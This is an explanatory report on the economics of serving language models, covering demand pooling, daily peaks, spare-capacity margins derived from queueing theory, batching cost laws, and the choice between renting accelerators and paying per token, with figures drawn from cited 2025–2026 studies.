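Pooling many customers smooths out random variation. Suppose customers are equally large and vary independently, and each one's demand has a standard deviation equal to its average. With n customers, the average total demand is n times that of one customer, but the standard deviation is only √n times as large, because some customers are busy while others are quiet. The standard deviation of the total is therefore 1/√n of its average.

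One of Alibaba's smaller models had 2,412 customers in the ServeGen trace, which would give a variation of only 2% if they were all equally large. But 29 of them sent 90% of the requests. Even if those 29 were equally large, the variation would be √(29 × (0.9/29)²), or about 17%, and the remaining customers would add almost nothing. A single big customer can therefore change the whole load. On one Tuesday night, the model's traffic became bursty around the time one large customer's requests peaked. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had steadier traffic, and its demand was less concentrated, with the top ten of its 25,913 customers sending half the requests.

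However, pooling more customers does little to flatten the daily cycle. If all 2,412 customers work the same hours, their demand rises and falls together, and adding more like them only raises the peak.

Models can also share GPUs. Most models on Chutes received little traffic, and because their busy and quiet periods tended to last, Nixon and colleagues suggest putting models with different busy periods on the same GPUs. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that pools GPUs this way on Alibaba's model marketplace. Particle.news reports in *Alibaba Cloud’s Aegaeon Cuts Nvidia GPU Needs by 82% in SOSP Paper* that 17.7% of the marketplace's allocated GPUs had been handling only 1.35% of requests, and that the system reduced the number needed for dozens of models from 1,192 to 213.

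That 82% saving applies only to rarely used models. If the 1,192 GPUs were the same ones that made up 17.7% of the total, the saving for the whole marketplace was about 14.5%. The saving also has little to do with the time of day, because a model that receives a request every few minutes still needs a loaded replica, which is mostly idle at both noon and midnight.

For popular models, the gain comes from moving machines between models as demand shifts. In Zhu's simulation, three models share 512 accelerators. When a launch doubles demand for the largest model, the fleet's management software raises that model's share from 216 accelerators to 360, taking the extra 144 from a model in its quiet hours. In one run, a fleet with fixed shares failed to serve 0.6 billion interactive tokens during the surge, compared with 0.01 billion for the flexible fleet.

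Jaiswal and colleagues simulated a week of Microsoft's traffic on a system that combined several kinds of pooling. It moved machines between models, routed requests among three US regions, and ran interactive and non-interactive work on the same machines. The system met the same latency limits with up to 25% fewer GPU-hours. This leaves more machines free to rent out, but does not by itself reduce Microsoft's bill, because Microsoft has the machines anyway.

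Pooling different services does little to flatten demand if the same people use them at similar times. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (Gemmi, Polese and Melodia, 2026) studies mobile networks whose base stations run on GPUs and could serve language models when phone traffic is low. It compares weekly phone traffic with language-model demand from the BurstGPT dataset and finds the two cycles only "slightly complementary".

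### What limits pooling

Distance matters less for language models than for most online services. Sending a request to another region can delay it by up to 200 milliseconds, according to Xia and colleagues. A typical web page takes only a few tens of milliseconds to process, so web companies usually serve each request in the nearest region. A language model often takes several seconds to finish an answer, so the delay is a small part of the total. But the first token usually arrives within several hundred milliseconds, and users waiting for it would notice another 200. Xia and colleagues' load balancer, SkyLB, therefore keeps requests local whenever it can.

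Moving a request can also mean losing its cache. Coding agents reuse a long cached history in a typical call, and a replica in another region would have to process all of that text again. SkyLB reduces the problem by sending requests from the same user or session to the same replicas where possible. Even within one region, Nixon and colleagues found that Chutes spread a heavy user's requests over many replicas at busy times, so several replicas stored copies of the same text. Pooling thus uses up some memory when memory is scarce. But 99% of cache reuse on Chutes happened within 15 minutes of the previous request, so a provider could move a user after a longer break and lose little.

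Laws and contracts may require data to stay in a particular country, so Jaiswal and colleagues considered only US regions. Time zones in the mainland United States differ by at most three hours, which was too little to lower the combined peak in the illustrative example. Most of the saving in their simulation therefore probably came from sharing machines between models and kinds of work, not from time differences.

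Some providers also have most of their customers in one time zone. At the Chinese router, 46.3% of requests came from Beijing and 42.8% from elsewhere in China, which has a single official time. These figures may reflect where requests entered the network or where customers had registered, rather than where customers were. If they are roughly right, though, pooling demand across Chinese cities would barely reduce the peak, and the 10.9% of requests from abroad are too few to make up for low demand at night.

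A region can take another's overflow only if it has the right model loaded. Deploying a model can take minutes or hours, so the provider has to load it before the peak. Each region also needs a minimum number of replicas of each model it serves, in case a machine fails. For a popular model this minimum adds little, but a hypothetical provider with 400 models, five regions and two replicas of each model per region would have 4,000 replicas loaded before it received any requests. It would do better to keep rarely used models in one or two regions, even though some requests would have to travel farther.

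### Are agents filling the night?

Agents can work while their users sleep, so if enough people left them running overnight, overnight demand would rise and the daily cycle would flatten. There is no good evidence yet that this is happening, and some signs suggest the opposite.

The daily and weekly cycles in demand on Chutes lasted through April 2026, even as agents became more common. Each user's requests came closer together in early 2026, and Nixon and colleagues think agents may be part of the reason. An agent that sends requests quickly during the working day raises peak demand without raising demand at night.

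*SMetric* (2026) comes closer to the question because it analyses two clusters that served only a commercial coding-agent product. The researchers recorded traffic between 10:00 and 12:00 on 29 May 2026, which they describe as peak usage hours. So even a service dedicated to agents had a recognisable daily peak in mid-2026, though two hours of data cannot show how far demand fell at night.

Automation can also make a peak higher. Requests at the Chinese router were concentrated in particular hours on weekdays and more spread out on weekends, and the researchers attribute much of this to batch jobs and automated workflows. But automated work does not have to follow office hours. The non-interactive requests in Microsoft's November 2024 traffic stayed steady all week.

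Settling the question would require comparing the same customers over successive months, using the same unit and time window, and counting overnight agent sessions separately. Nixon and colleagues have published their full year of requests, so researchers could already calculate how the peak-to-trough ratio changed on Chutes. Separating the agents would be harder, because the trace does not include prompts or mark which requests belong to the same session.

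## Why do providers hold enough machines for the busiest hour?

Suppose a provider needs 100 accelerators for 12 daytime hours and 40 for 12 nighttime hours. Each accelerator costs $60 a day, or $2.50 an hour, whether it is busy or idle. A fleet of 100 costs $6,000 a day, and 60 of its accelerators are idle at night. Customers use 100 × 12 + 40 × 12 = 1,680 accelerator-hours a day, so each used hour costs an average of $6,000 ÷ 1,680 = $3.57, which is 43% more than the $2.50 the provider pays per hour.

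If customers need one more accelerator during the day, the provider has to add a machine, which costs $60 a day. That machine does 12 hours of extra work, so each extra peak hour costs $5. At night, an idle machine can take the extra work, so the provider pays only for the extra electricity, which is about 3 cents an hour using Zhu's figures, or 35 cents for the whole night.

| Change in demand (illustrative) | Extra accelerator-hours a day | Fleet needed | Change in daily cost |
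|---|---|---|---|
| 20 more accelerators in use at night | 240 | 100 | about +$7 |
| 20 more accelerators in use by day | 240 | 120 | about +$1,207 |
| Work for 10 accelerators moves from day to night | 0 | 90 | −$600 |

The first two changes add the same amount of work, but the second costs about 170 times as much. The third adds no work and cuts the bill by a tenth.

These results depend on the provider paying for all 100 accelerators through the night. If it could return 60 of them every evening and rent them again every morning at the same hourly price, its bill would fall to $4,200 a day. But at the Amazon prices Xia and colleagues quote, hourly rental costs 2.6 times as much as a long reservation. Reserving 40 accelerators and renting the other 60 by the hour would cost about $7,100 a day, more than keeping all 100.

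### Why can't capacity follow demand?

A model provider cannot generate answers before the busiest hour because it does not have the prompts yet. It also cannot save unused accelerator time from the night for the next day. Some customers can wait until night for their answers, but a person in the middle of a chat cannot.

Loading a model takes time too. Jaiswal and colleagues describe a replica that can process 4,000 tokens a second. If software adds a second replica only when traffic reaches that limit, the new replica is ready five minutes later, and the service misses its latency target until then. Lowering the trigger to 3,500 tokens a second starts the loading sooner, but then a small burst can make the software load an unneeded replica.

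Engineers have shortened parts of this delay. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports copying the weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters to eight more servers in 0.32 seconds, compared with about 87 seconds for existing production software. The 0.32 seconds covers only moving the weights, and only between servers in one tightly linked rack.

*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* deals with the rest of the start-up, which in its tests took far longer than loading the weights. The researchers let servers share the results of steps such as compiling the model and did other preparation in advance. This cut start-up times for six small models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. In a simulated cluster of 16 servers, the share of requests that timed out fell from 15.6% to 2.1%.

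Faster loading lets a provider keep fewer spare replicas of each model, because the provider can move accelerators between models sooner. But it doesn't add accelerators, so if all the provider's models are busy at two in the afternoon, none are free to move.

Loading time also matters less when demand is predictable. In Quanyan Zhu's simulated fleet, software that moves accelerators between models and adjusts prices raised profit by 7.1%. Tripling every loading time reduced this gain only to 7.0%, because the software loaded replicas before the daily rise in demand. Slow loading hurt only when demand was unexpected.

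The cost of each move had a larger effect. Loading a replica uses energy, and unloading one interrupts work in progress and discards its caches. A move pays off only if the extra replica's total value over the surge exceeds the cost of loading and later unloading it. When that cost was $12 for a replica of the largest model, Zhu's software moved machines for surges of at least an hour and a half. At $120 the surge had to last at least three hours, and at $480 at least six. The replicas already loaded have to handle shorter surges.

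New hardware takes months to arrive. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) cites Taiwanese supply-chain reports of waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of the B300, one of NVIDIA's most powerful accelerators. The wait for GB300 racks is 14 to 26 weeks. A provider that ordered B300s in late November 2026 could wait until early September 2027. According to *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), NVIDIA has indicated that its supply of chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of customers' needs in 2027.

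The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of machines among sellers, so a provider may sometimes be able to rent machines much sooner than it could buy them. But if the rental contract runs for months, the provider also pays for the machines at night, when demand is usually lower.

The wait for hardware is therefore the main reason a provider must already have enough accelerators for its peak. The time it takes to load a model determines how many of those accelerators must have the right model ready before requests arrive.

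### How large a safety margin does random demand require?

Even a provider that knew its average demand for two in the afternoon exactly would need some spare machines, because requests arrive unevenly within the hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a rule for how many. Suppose that each machine handles one request at a time, that customers act independently, and that on average the work in progress would keep R machines busy. The number of requests in progress then has a standard deviation of about √R. To keep waiting rare, the provider needs

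N = R + c√R

machines, where a larger c means that fewer requests wait. This is the square-root staffing rule. With c = 2 it gives:

| Average machines busy, R | Margin, 2√R | Machines needed, N | Average utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 1,064 | 94% |

The larger fleet has 100 times the demand but needs only 63 times as many machines. The chance that a request has to wait, calculated with the standard Erlang C formula, is about 3% in both fleets. Waits are also shorter in the larger fleet because machines become free more often. If service times follow the formula's assumptions, the average wait for requests that have to wait is one-seventh of a typical service time in the small fleet and one sixty-fourth in the large one.

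Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar economies of scale in *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM*, using a planning tool that combines queueing formulas and simulation. They took request lengths from a Microsoft Azure trace and raised traffic 16-fold, from 25 to 400 requests a second. The fleet grew 5.75-fold, from 4 GPUs to 23. Most of the economies came at low traffic. Doubling traffic from 25 to 50 requests a second took one extra GPU, whereas doubling it from 200 to 400 nearly doubled the fleet, from 12 GPUs to 23.

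This economy of scale can disappear in larger fleets. *FleetOpt* (2026), another planning study, calculated that a workload with many agents would need 240, 480 and 1,199 GPUs at 100, 200 and 500 requests a second, almost exactly in proportion to the traffic. Under the square-root rule with c = 2, a workload that needs 240 GPUs at 100 requests a second would need only about 1,120 at 500. A fixed ceiling on utilisation, like the 85% that Chen and colleagues impose in their tool, would produce this proportional growth.

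### Where the square-root rule fails

A replica works on many requests at once, and one more request usually slows the others a little, so the rule's assumption that a machine is either busy or free doesn't hold. There is therefore no fixed number of busy machines to use as R in the formula. Chen and colleagues model a 70-billion-parameter model on an A100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2020. With n requests in the batch, each decode step takes 8 + 0.65n milliseconds. A single user would get about 116 tokens a second. With 128 requests, each user would get about 11, but the GPU's total output would be about 12 times as high.

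Treating each replica as one machine also exaggerates the random variation, because the fluctuation is in the number of requests. Ten full replicas with 100 requests each have 1,000 requests in progress. Under the rule, the provider needs room for 1,064 requests, or 11 replicas instead of 17.

Requests also differ in how much memory they take. By Chen and colleagues' figures, an A100 can hold the caches of 128 requests of about 8,000 tokens each, but only 16 requests of about 65,000. A few long documents can therefore fill a GPU that would otherwise serve many short chats. For this reason, *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more mathematics in the design of serving systems, recommends planning formulas that account for both computation and cache memory. These formulas give the smallest fleet that keeps the queue from growing forever, but meeting a latency promise can require a larger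 one.

Other features of real demand make the margin larger than the rule suggests. Programs send requests in bursts, and a forecast can be wrong about all customers at once. Zhu's simulation assumes that demand strays from its usual daily pattern with a standard deviation of 10%. An error of this kind grows in proportion to the fleet, while independent random variation grows only with the square root. Combining the two gives

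N = R + c√(R + (0.1R)²).

With c = 2, R = 10 still requires 17 machines, but R = 1,000 requires 1,210 instead of 1,064, and average utilisation falls from 94% to 83%. Large fleets can still run at higher utilisation than small ones, but beyond a certain size the forecast error determines how much spare capacity is needed, and further growth barely raises utilisation.

### Can 10% spare capacity be enough when 70% is not?

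Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100s serving coding agents at 20 requests a second. The 99th-percentile time to the first token was 1,052 milliseconds, above the promised limit of 1,000, even though the fleet ran at about 30% utilisation and had ample spare capacity according to the Erlang C formula. Some of the agents' tasks lasted five minutes and occupied memory the whole time, so short requests had to wait behind them.

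Adding machines was only a small part of the remedy. The researchers reserved two GPUs for short requests and gave long ones a separate pool of 23. The 99th-percentile time fell to 17 milliseconds for short requests and 147 for long ones, at 4% more cost. The workload was synthetic, so the exact numbers call for some caution. Another test in the same paper gave 495 milliseconds for what appears to be the same 25-GPU arrangement. Both figures are within the promised limit, but they differ widely.

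Du, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility*, got a much more favorable result on real hardware. They ran two replicas of a model with 8 billion parameters, each on one A100. They set a latency limit of 2.5 seconds for the first token and an average of 50 milliseconds for each later one. They measured the highest output that met this limit, 475 tokens a second, then replayed the fluctuations in three 15-minute stretches of real traffic, scaled to different average loads. At 85% and 90% of the maximum, all three stretches met the limit. At 95%, one failed. A margin of 10% was therefore enough in this test, though three stretches are a small sample.

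The two papers measure utilisation differently, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Du and colleagues' 90% is a share of the output their machines could produce while meeting the latency target. Chen and colleagues' 30% comes from a queueing formula that does not account for that target. Their fleet missed the latency target at 20 requests a second, so its utilisation at that rate was above 100% by Du and colleagues' measure.

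The two studies also used different workloads. Du and colleagues sent ordinary benchmark questions, while Chen and colleagues mixed short requests with tasks of up to 300 seconds. If a provider separates long tasks from short ones, a modest margin of spare capacity may be enough for each group. Without that separation, low utilisation offers little protection.

Du and colleagues' hardware test covers fluctuations around an average the provider already knows. In a separate simulation, they added forecast errors with a standard deviation of up to 10%. At the largest errors, a schedule with a 10% margin served 99.34% of tokens, compared with 96.61% without the margin. The margin raised the cost per token by 3.33%. That cost is mainly energy, carbon charges and penalties for lower-quality answers. It does not include buying GPUs, so a provider that had to buy a tenth more machines to get the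 margin would pay considerably more.

### How often should a provider fall short?

No number of spare machines covers every surge, so a provider has to decide how often it is willing to run out. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller wastes money by ordering too many and loses sales by ordering too few.

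Let k be the cost of holding one more replica for an hour. Let V be what that replica saves in an hour when demand exceeds the rest of the fleet, that is, the revenue that the provider would have lost plus any penalty for the broken promise. If P is the probability that demand exceeds capacity, the extra replica saves P × V on average. The provider should keep adding replicas as long as this is more than k, and stop when

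P = k ÷ V.

Zhu gives illustrative figures for a small model. One replica occupies one accelerator, so k is $2.50. It produces 48 million tokens an hour, which sell for 15 cents a million, or $7.20 in total. Zhu assumes that each lost token also costs the provider five times its price in service credits and goodwill, so V is $43.20. The best shortfall rate is then 2.50 ÷ 43.20 = 5.8%.

This is the share of time in which demand exceeds capacity by any amount. The share of tokens affected is much smaller, because the excess is usually slight. In Zhu's simulated week, which included a surge and a forced power cut, a fleet with a fixed allocation of machines missed its promised speed on 0.25% of interactive tokens.

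The best shortfall rate depends heavily on the assumed penalty. It would be 35% with no penalty beyond the lost sale, but 1.7% with a penalty of 20 times the price. A provider should therefore hold far more spare capacity if its customers would leave after one afternoon of poor service than if they would try again.

With the same figures, an accelerator that costs $60 a day and saves $43.20 in each hour of shortage pays for itself if the provider needs it for more than 1.4 hours a day, or 5.8% of the day. The 12-hour daytime peak in the two-period example is far longer than that, but a daily half-hour spike is too short to justify the machine.

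### Why selling spare capacity leads to a larger fleet

So far, a replica that interactive users do not need has earned nothing. Suppose the provider can sell its idle time for s dollars an hour to customers who accept interruptions. An extra replica then earns V when there is a shortage and s the rest of the time, and the provider should stop adding replicas when

P × V + (1 − P) × s = k, or P = (k − s) ÷ (V − s).

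If idle time brings in half the replica's cost, s is $1.25, and the best shortfall rate becomes 1.25 ÷ 41.95 = 3.0%. This is Zhu's result for the small model, down from 5.8%. The rate falls from 6.9% to 3.6% for his medium model and from 7.7% to 4.0% for his large one. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, the small model's drop means raising the margin from about 16% to about 19% of expected demand.

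Selling idle capacity makes it worthwhile to hold more machines for interactive users, which makes their service more reliable. But the provider must be able to take the machines back quickly. Jaiswal and colleagues describe how Microsoft leases idle replicas of common models to outside customers and can reclaim them in about a minute. At times, a quarter of the replicas in a region were leased out.

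### What happens if the provider builds less?

Providers do not try to serve every possible peak. As Zhu notes, they set rate limits, and some sell cheaper services that may be slow or unavailable at busy times. They can also delay requests or answer them more slowly. One could therefore object that the busiest hour does not determine the size of the fleet.

If the two-period provider had 90 accelerators instead of 100, it would save $600 a day but be 10 accelerators short during every daytime hour. If it queued requests in order of arrival, the backlog would reach 120 accelerator-hours by evening, when a new user would wait 80 minutes for an answer. The provider would clear the backlog in 2.4 hours at night, when it would have 50 spare machines. A queue works well for a burst of a few seconds or for deferrable work, but during a 12-hour peak it makes interactive users wait too long.

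A provider that refused the excess requests would lose sales. If each accelerator-hour brings in $7.20, as for Zhu's small model, the provider loses $864 of revenue a day to save $600. With Zhu's penalty, the loss is $5,184. If the shortage lasts only one hour a day, refusing requests saves more than it loses, because the provider gives up $72 in sales, or $432 with the penalty, to save the same $600.

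A provider can serve peak demand with fewer machines if it lets answers slow down. One replica of Zhu's medium-sized model produces 4,170 tokens a second when each user gets 50 tokens a second. If the provider lets the speed per user drop to about 25, the replica can run a larger batch and produce 6,290 tokens a second, or 51% more. The provider could then serve the same peak with about two-thirds as many machines. This estimate covers only writing answers, because Zhu's analysis leaves out reading prompts, which larger batches would not speed up in the same way.

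A provider can also lower the quality of its answers. Du and colleagues simulate a fleet that stores some copies of its models at lower numerical precision, which saves memory. For a 405-billion-parameter model, they report that halving the precision from 16 bits to 8 raises output per GPU 2.3 times and lowers quality scores by about 1%. At high load, the option to switch precision raised the share of tokens served from 99.28% to 99.97%, although 65% of demand in that test had to stay at full precision.

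Each of these methods lets the provider buy fewer machines, but it also makes customers wait longer, gives them slower or poorer answers, or loses the provider sales. Comparing two providers' hardware bills can therefore mislead, because the one with fewer machines may be giving its customers longer waits or worse answers.

Short spikes in demand are often too brief for an extra machine to earn back its cost. The daily working-hours peak lasts long enough to cover the cost of the machines that serve it, unless customers will accept slower answers. Jaiswal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that large cloud companies typically hold more GPU capacity than they need because they put their users' experience first.

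## How does a partly used fleet change the cost of a token?

A provider's average cost per token is the hourly cost of its fleet divided by the tokens the fleet produces per hour. The hourly cost hardly changes with the amount of work, so when the fleet produces half as many tokens, each one costs about twice as much.

Suppose the example provider from earlier runs the medium-sized model from Zhu's simulated fleet. One replica uses two accelerators, costs $5 an hour and can produce about 15 million tokens an hour at its promised speed. Covering the peak with a 10% margin takes eight replicas, which cost $40 an hour.

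| Part of the day (illustrative) | Tokens per hour | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 40 million | 33% | $1.00 |
| Ordinary hours | 70 million | 58% | $0.57 |
| Busiest hours | 100 million | 83% | $0.40 |
| Whole day | 65 million on average | 54% | $0.62 |

The whole-day cost per million tokens is $960 divided by 1,560, or about $0.62. Averaging the 24 hourly costs would give $0.69, which is too high because it gives a night hour the same weight as a busy hour with 2.5 times as many tokens.

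If every replica were full all day, a million tokens would cost 33 cents. The actual cost is the full-load cost divided by utilisation, here 33 cents ÷ 54% = 62 cents. The peak accounts for most of the difference. If the same 1,560 million tokens arrived evenly through the day, five replicas would be enough, and a million tokens would cost 38 cents.

### Idle replicas and small batches

At night this provider could pack its requests into three replicas and leave five empty, or spread them over all eight. Either way it pays $40 an hour for 40 million tokens, so the cost per token is the same.

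Spreading requests across eight replicas uses the spare capacity to give users faster answers than the provider promised, while packing them onto three frees ten accelerators for other work. With eight replicas, each batch holds about 17 requests and each user gets 83 tokens a second, compared with about 67 requests and 56 tokens a second with three. A provider should therefore pack its requests if it can lend out or reassign the freed accelerators; otherwise, it may as well spread them.

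*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured idle replicas in part of Ant Group's fleet, using a week of requests to rarely used models on 1,100 accelerators. If each model had been put to sleep after 60 seconds without a request, 47.8% of the accelerator time would have been spent asleep. The true idle share was higher, because this figure leaves out the first minute of every gap between requests. Roughly 3,000 more accelerators held models with no real traffic, which the company kept for tests and for returning to earlier versions.

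How much of that idle time the company can use depends on how fast a model can wake. Shi and colleagues calculate that it could lend about 38% of the accelerator time to other work if waking took five seconds, but less than 8% without breaking its latency limits if a restart took 240 seconds. Both figures are upper bounds because they assume there is always other work to run. The study doesn't report how full the batches were when the models were awake, so the fleet's utilisation was probably well below the 52% of time that remained.

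### How does a fuller batch lower the cost?

Zhu describes decoding with a simple law. A replica with b requests in its batch takes

step time = t₀ + t₁ × b

to produce one token for each of them. Here t₀ is the time to read the model's weights, and t₁ is the extra time to read one request's cache. Since each step produces b tokens, the replica's output is

throughput = b ÷ (t₀ + t₁ × b).

For the medium model, Zhu's illustrative values are 10 milliseconds for t₀ and 0.12 milliseconds for t₁. At $5 an hour, the cost of a million output tokens works out at

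$13.89 ÷ b + $0.17.

The first term is the cost of reading the weights, which all requests in the batch share. The second is the cost of each request's own cache, which sharing a batch does not reduce.

| Requests in the batch (illustrative) | Step time | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the replica | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 | $14.06 |
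| 8 | 11.0 ms | 91 | 730 | $1.90 |
| 83 | 20.0 ms | 50 | 4,158 | $0.33 |
| 256 | 40.7 ms | 25 | 6,287 | $0.22 |

Increasing the batch from one request to eight cuts the cost by 86% and slows each user by only 8%. Increasing it from 83 to 256 saves just 11 cents and halves each user's speed. Small batches are therefore very expensive, but a provider saves little by adding requests to a batch that is already large.

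### When does the law fail?

The law treats t₁ as fixed, but it grows with the length of the conversation. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), which studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times, divides the time of one pass into a fixed part, a part proportional to the number of requests and a part proportional to the number of cached tokens. If every request has twice as much history, the last part doubles. *Threshold-Based Exclusive Batching for LLM Inference* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this. On an NVIDIA H200, steps slowed as the history grew, but the time for calculations with the weights barely changed, which suggests that reading the cache caused the slowdown. Whatever the law predicts, longer histories also leave room for fewer requests in memory, so the rest have to wait.

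The assumption that t₀ is fixed does not hold for many large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights are divided into groups called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, consider a model in which each token uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer. A batch of 16 requests needs about 82 experts per layer, because different tokens use different ones. The expert weights that the replica reads per token therefore fall by only 36%, compared with 94% if all tokens used the same weights. A batch of 64 uses nearly every expert, so further requests add little reading. A provider of such a model therefore needs a larger batch to benefit much from sharing weight reads.

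The law also leaves out the prompt. Reading a new prompt in the same batch slows the other users' answers, and it takes machine time of its own. Pandey, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference*, write the accelerator time of a whole request as

P + O × D,

where P is the accelerator time for the prompt, O is the number of output tokens and D is the accelerator time for each. The costs in the table above cover only D. For a coding agent that sends long prompts and gets short answers, P can be the larger part.

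### What does a promised speed cost?

A promise of 50 tokens a second leaves 20 milliseconds for each step. Reading the medium model's weights takes 10 milliseconds, and the other 10 are enough for about 83 requests at 0.12 milliseconds each. Deferrable work has no such time limit, so its batch can grow until memory is full, at 256 requests in Zhu's example. The larger batch gives the 51% higher output mentioned earlier, so each interactive token uses as much capacity as 1.51 deferrable ones.

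| Model (illustrative) | Promised tokens per second | Interactive batch | Cost per million interactive tokens | Cost per million deferrable tokens | Capacity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 1 accelerator | 100 | 133 | $0.05 | $0.04 | 1.24 |
| Medium, 2 accelerators | 50 | 83 | $0.33 | $0.22 | 1.51 |
| Large, 8 accelerators | 30 | 133 | $1.39 | $0.99 | 1.40 |

These costs assume full batches and $2.50 per accelerator-hour. They also assume that the provider keeps interactive and deferrable requests on separate replicas, because one interactive request forces its whole batch to stay small.

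A provider that ignores the ratio will overestimate how many interactive tokens its replicas can produce at the peak. Twenty medium replicas can produce about 126,000 deferrable tokens a second, but only about 83,000 interactive ones.

The cost rises steeply as the promised speed approaches the replica's maximum, which is just under 100 tokens a second for the medium model. At 80 tokens a second, only about 21 requests fit in the batch, and a million tokens cost 83 cents.

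SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, which uses a July 2026 cost model, reports costs at 200 tokens a second per user. For DeepSeek V4 Pro with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, a million tokens cost $1.41 on NVIDIA's B300 and $5.92 on its GB200 rack, while AMD's MI355X cannot reach that speed. In long agent sessions, the B300 cannot reach it either. The chips ran different serving software, which may explain part of the gap.

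### Measured costs at low load

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how the cost of a token changes with the number of requests. The tests used a cloud machine with two H100 GPUs, priced at $13.96 an hour, or $6.98 per GPU. They covered Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all its 8 billion weights for every token, and two mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token. Mixtral 8x7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion and needed both GPUs.

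Each model ran at 16-bit and 8-bit precision and at seven load levels, from 1 to 200 requests a second, which makes 42 tests. Every request had a 512-token prompt and a 256-token answer, and Patil charged the whole cost of the GPUs to the output. For Llama at 16 bits he found:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of the lowest cost | Time within which 99% of first tokens arrived |
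|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 | 0.05 s |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 | 0.71 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 | 0.08 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.18 | 0.26 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 1.02 | 0.99 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.00 | 5.0 s |
| 200 | $0.31 | 1.00 | 7.4 s |

(A few slow requests caused the 0.71 seconds at the second level.) Across the six set-ups, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million tokens. At one request a second, each set-up's cost per token was between 17.5 and 36.3 times its lowest.

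Much of this follows from arithmetic. One request a second produces about 920,000 output tokens an hour, so at $6.98 an hour, any model on one GPU costs about $7.60 per million output tokens. The multiple depends on the request rate at which the tests start. Starting at half a request a second would raise it for Llama from 24.4 to about 49. The tests were needed to find the point at which the GPU can take no more work, which is about 6,200 tokens a second for Llama.

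Most of the loss came from tiny batches rather than idle time. At one request a second, each answer took less than two seconds, so on average fewer than two requests were in progress. If requests arrived independently, the GPU was completely idle for only about a fifth of the time.

Patil argues that cost calculators wrongly treat utilisation as an input. He surveyed more than 15 and found that they ask users to supply it or silently assume 100%, although it results from the number of requests, the model, its precision and the latency limit. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) is one of his examples. It counts 120.4 million tokens a month for a GPU that produces 190 tokens a second, which implies 176 hours of nonstop output at full speed.

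His argument is right for an organisation with one machine and a given number of users. A provider with a large fleet also decides how many replicas to keep, so its utilisation depends on both that number and demand. The provider can calculate its utilisation from its own logs and correctly use that figure in a calculator. Guessing the figure, or copying it from a benchmark run at full load, is a mistake.

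Interactive services also can't achieve the lowest costs in these tests, because at those loads some users waited many seconds for the first token. Patil therefore required 99% of requests to meet limits of 300 milliseconds for the first token and 50 for each later one. The cheapest load level that met both limits cost 1.13 to 1.91 times as much as full load, depending on the set-up. These ratios are probably somewhat too high, because he tested load levels that were far apart. For example, Llama at 16 bits met the limits at 25 requests a second and failed at 50, but it might have met them at 35.

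### Should an organisation rent accelerators or pay per token?

Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, give a formula for the monthly volume at which renting a machine costs the same as buying tokens:

V* = c × h ÷ p,

where c is the machine's hourly price, h is the number of hours in the month and p is the price of a token. An A100 at $3.07 an hour costs about $2,241 a month. If tokens cost 60 cents a million, the organisation must use 3.7 billion a month to break even, and at 15 cents it must use 14.9 billion.

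The machine must also be able to produce that many. If it can produce at most Θ tokens an hour at the speed the users need, the break-even utilisation is

U* = c ÷ (p × Θ).

Zhu's medium model sells for 80 cents per million tokens, so U* is 5 ÷ (0.80 × 15), or 42%. An organisation that would use less than 42% of a replica's capacity pays less by buying tokens than by renting. If the formula gives more than 100%, renting costs more at any load.

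Two organisations might each use 180 million tokens a day. One runs an international service with steady demand, and the other has all its demand in six office hours.

| 180 million tokens a day (illustrative) | Steady demand | Six office hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per hour while in use | 7.5 million | 30 million |
| Replicas needed | 1 | 2 |
| Utilisation over the day | 50% | 25% |
| Cost of renting all day | $120 | $240 |
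| Cost of buying tokens | $144 | $144 |

The steady user saves $24 a day by renting, while the office user would lose $96. Renting two replicas for only six hours would cost $60 at the same hourly price. But at the Amazon prices quoted earlier, hourly rental costs about 2.6 times as much as a long reservation. That raises the cost to about $157, which is still more than buying tokens. The steady user would also lose the saving by renting a second replica in case the first fails, because that would double the rent to $240.

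Bursts that last only seconds affect the cost much less. When Patil made requests arrive more unevenly at the same average rate, the cost changed by less than 1%. However, he tested only one set-up with a fixed number of GPUs, so he could not measure the cost of adding a machine for a burst that lasts hours.

Patil reports that at one request a second, Mixtral on two rented GPUs costs $15.25 per million output tokens, slightly more than the $15 charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison leaves out the $3 that Anthropic charged per million input tokens. With input included, the same traffic would cost about $19.35 an hour on Claude and $13.96 on the rented GPUs, making Claude more expensive. Claude is also far more capable than Mixtral, so few buyers would choose between them on price alone.

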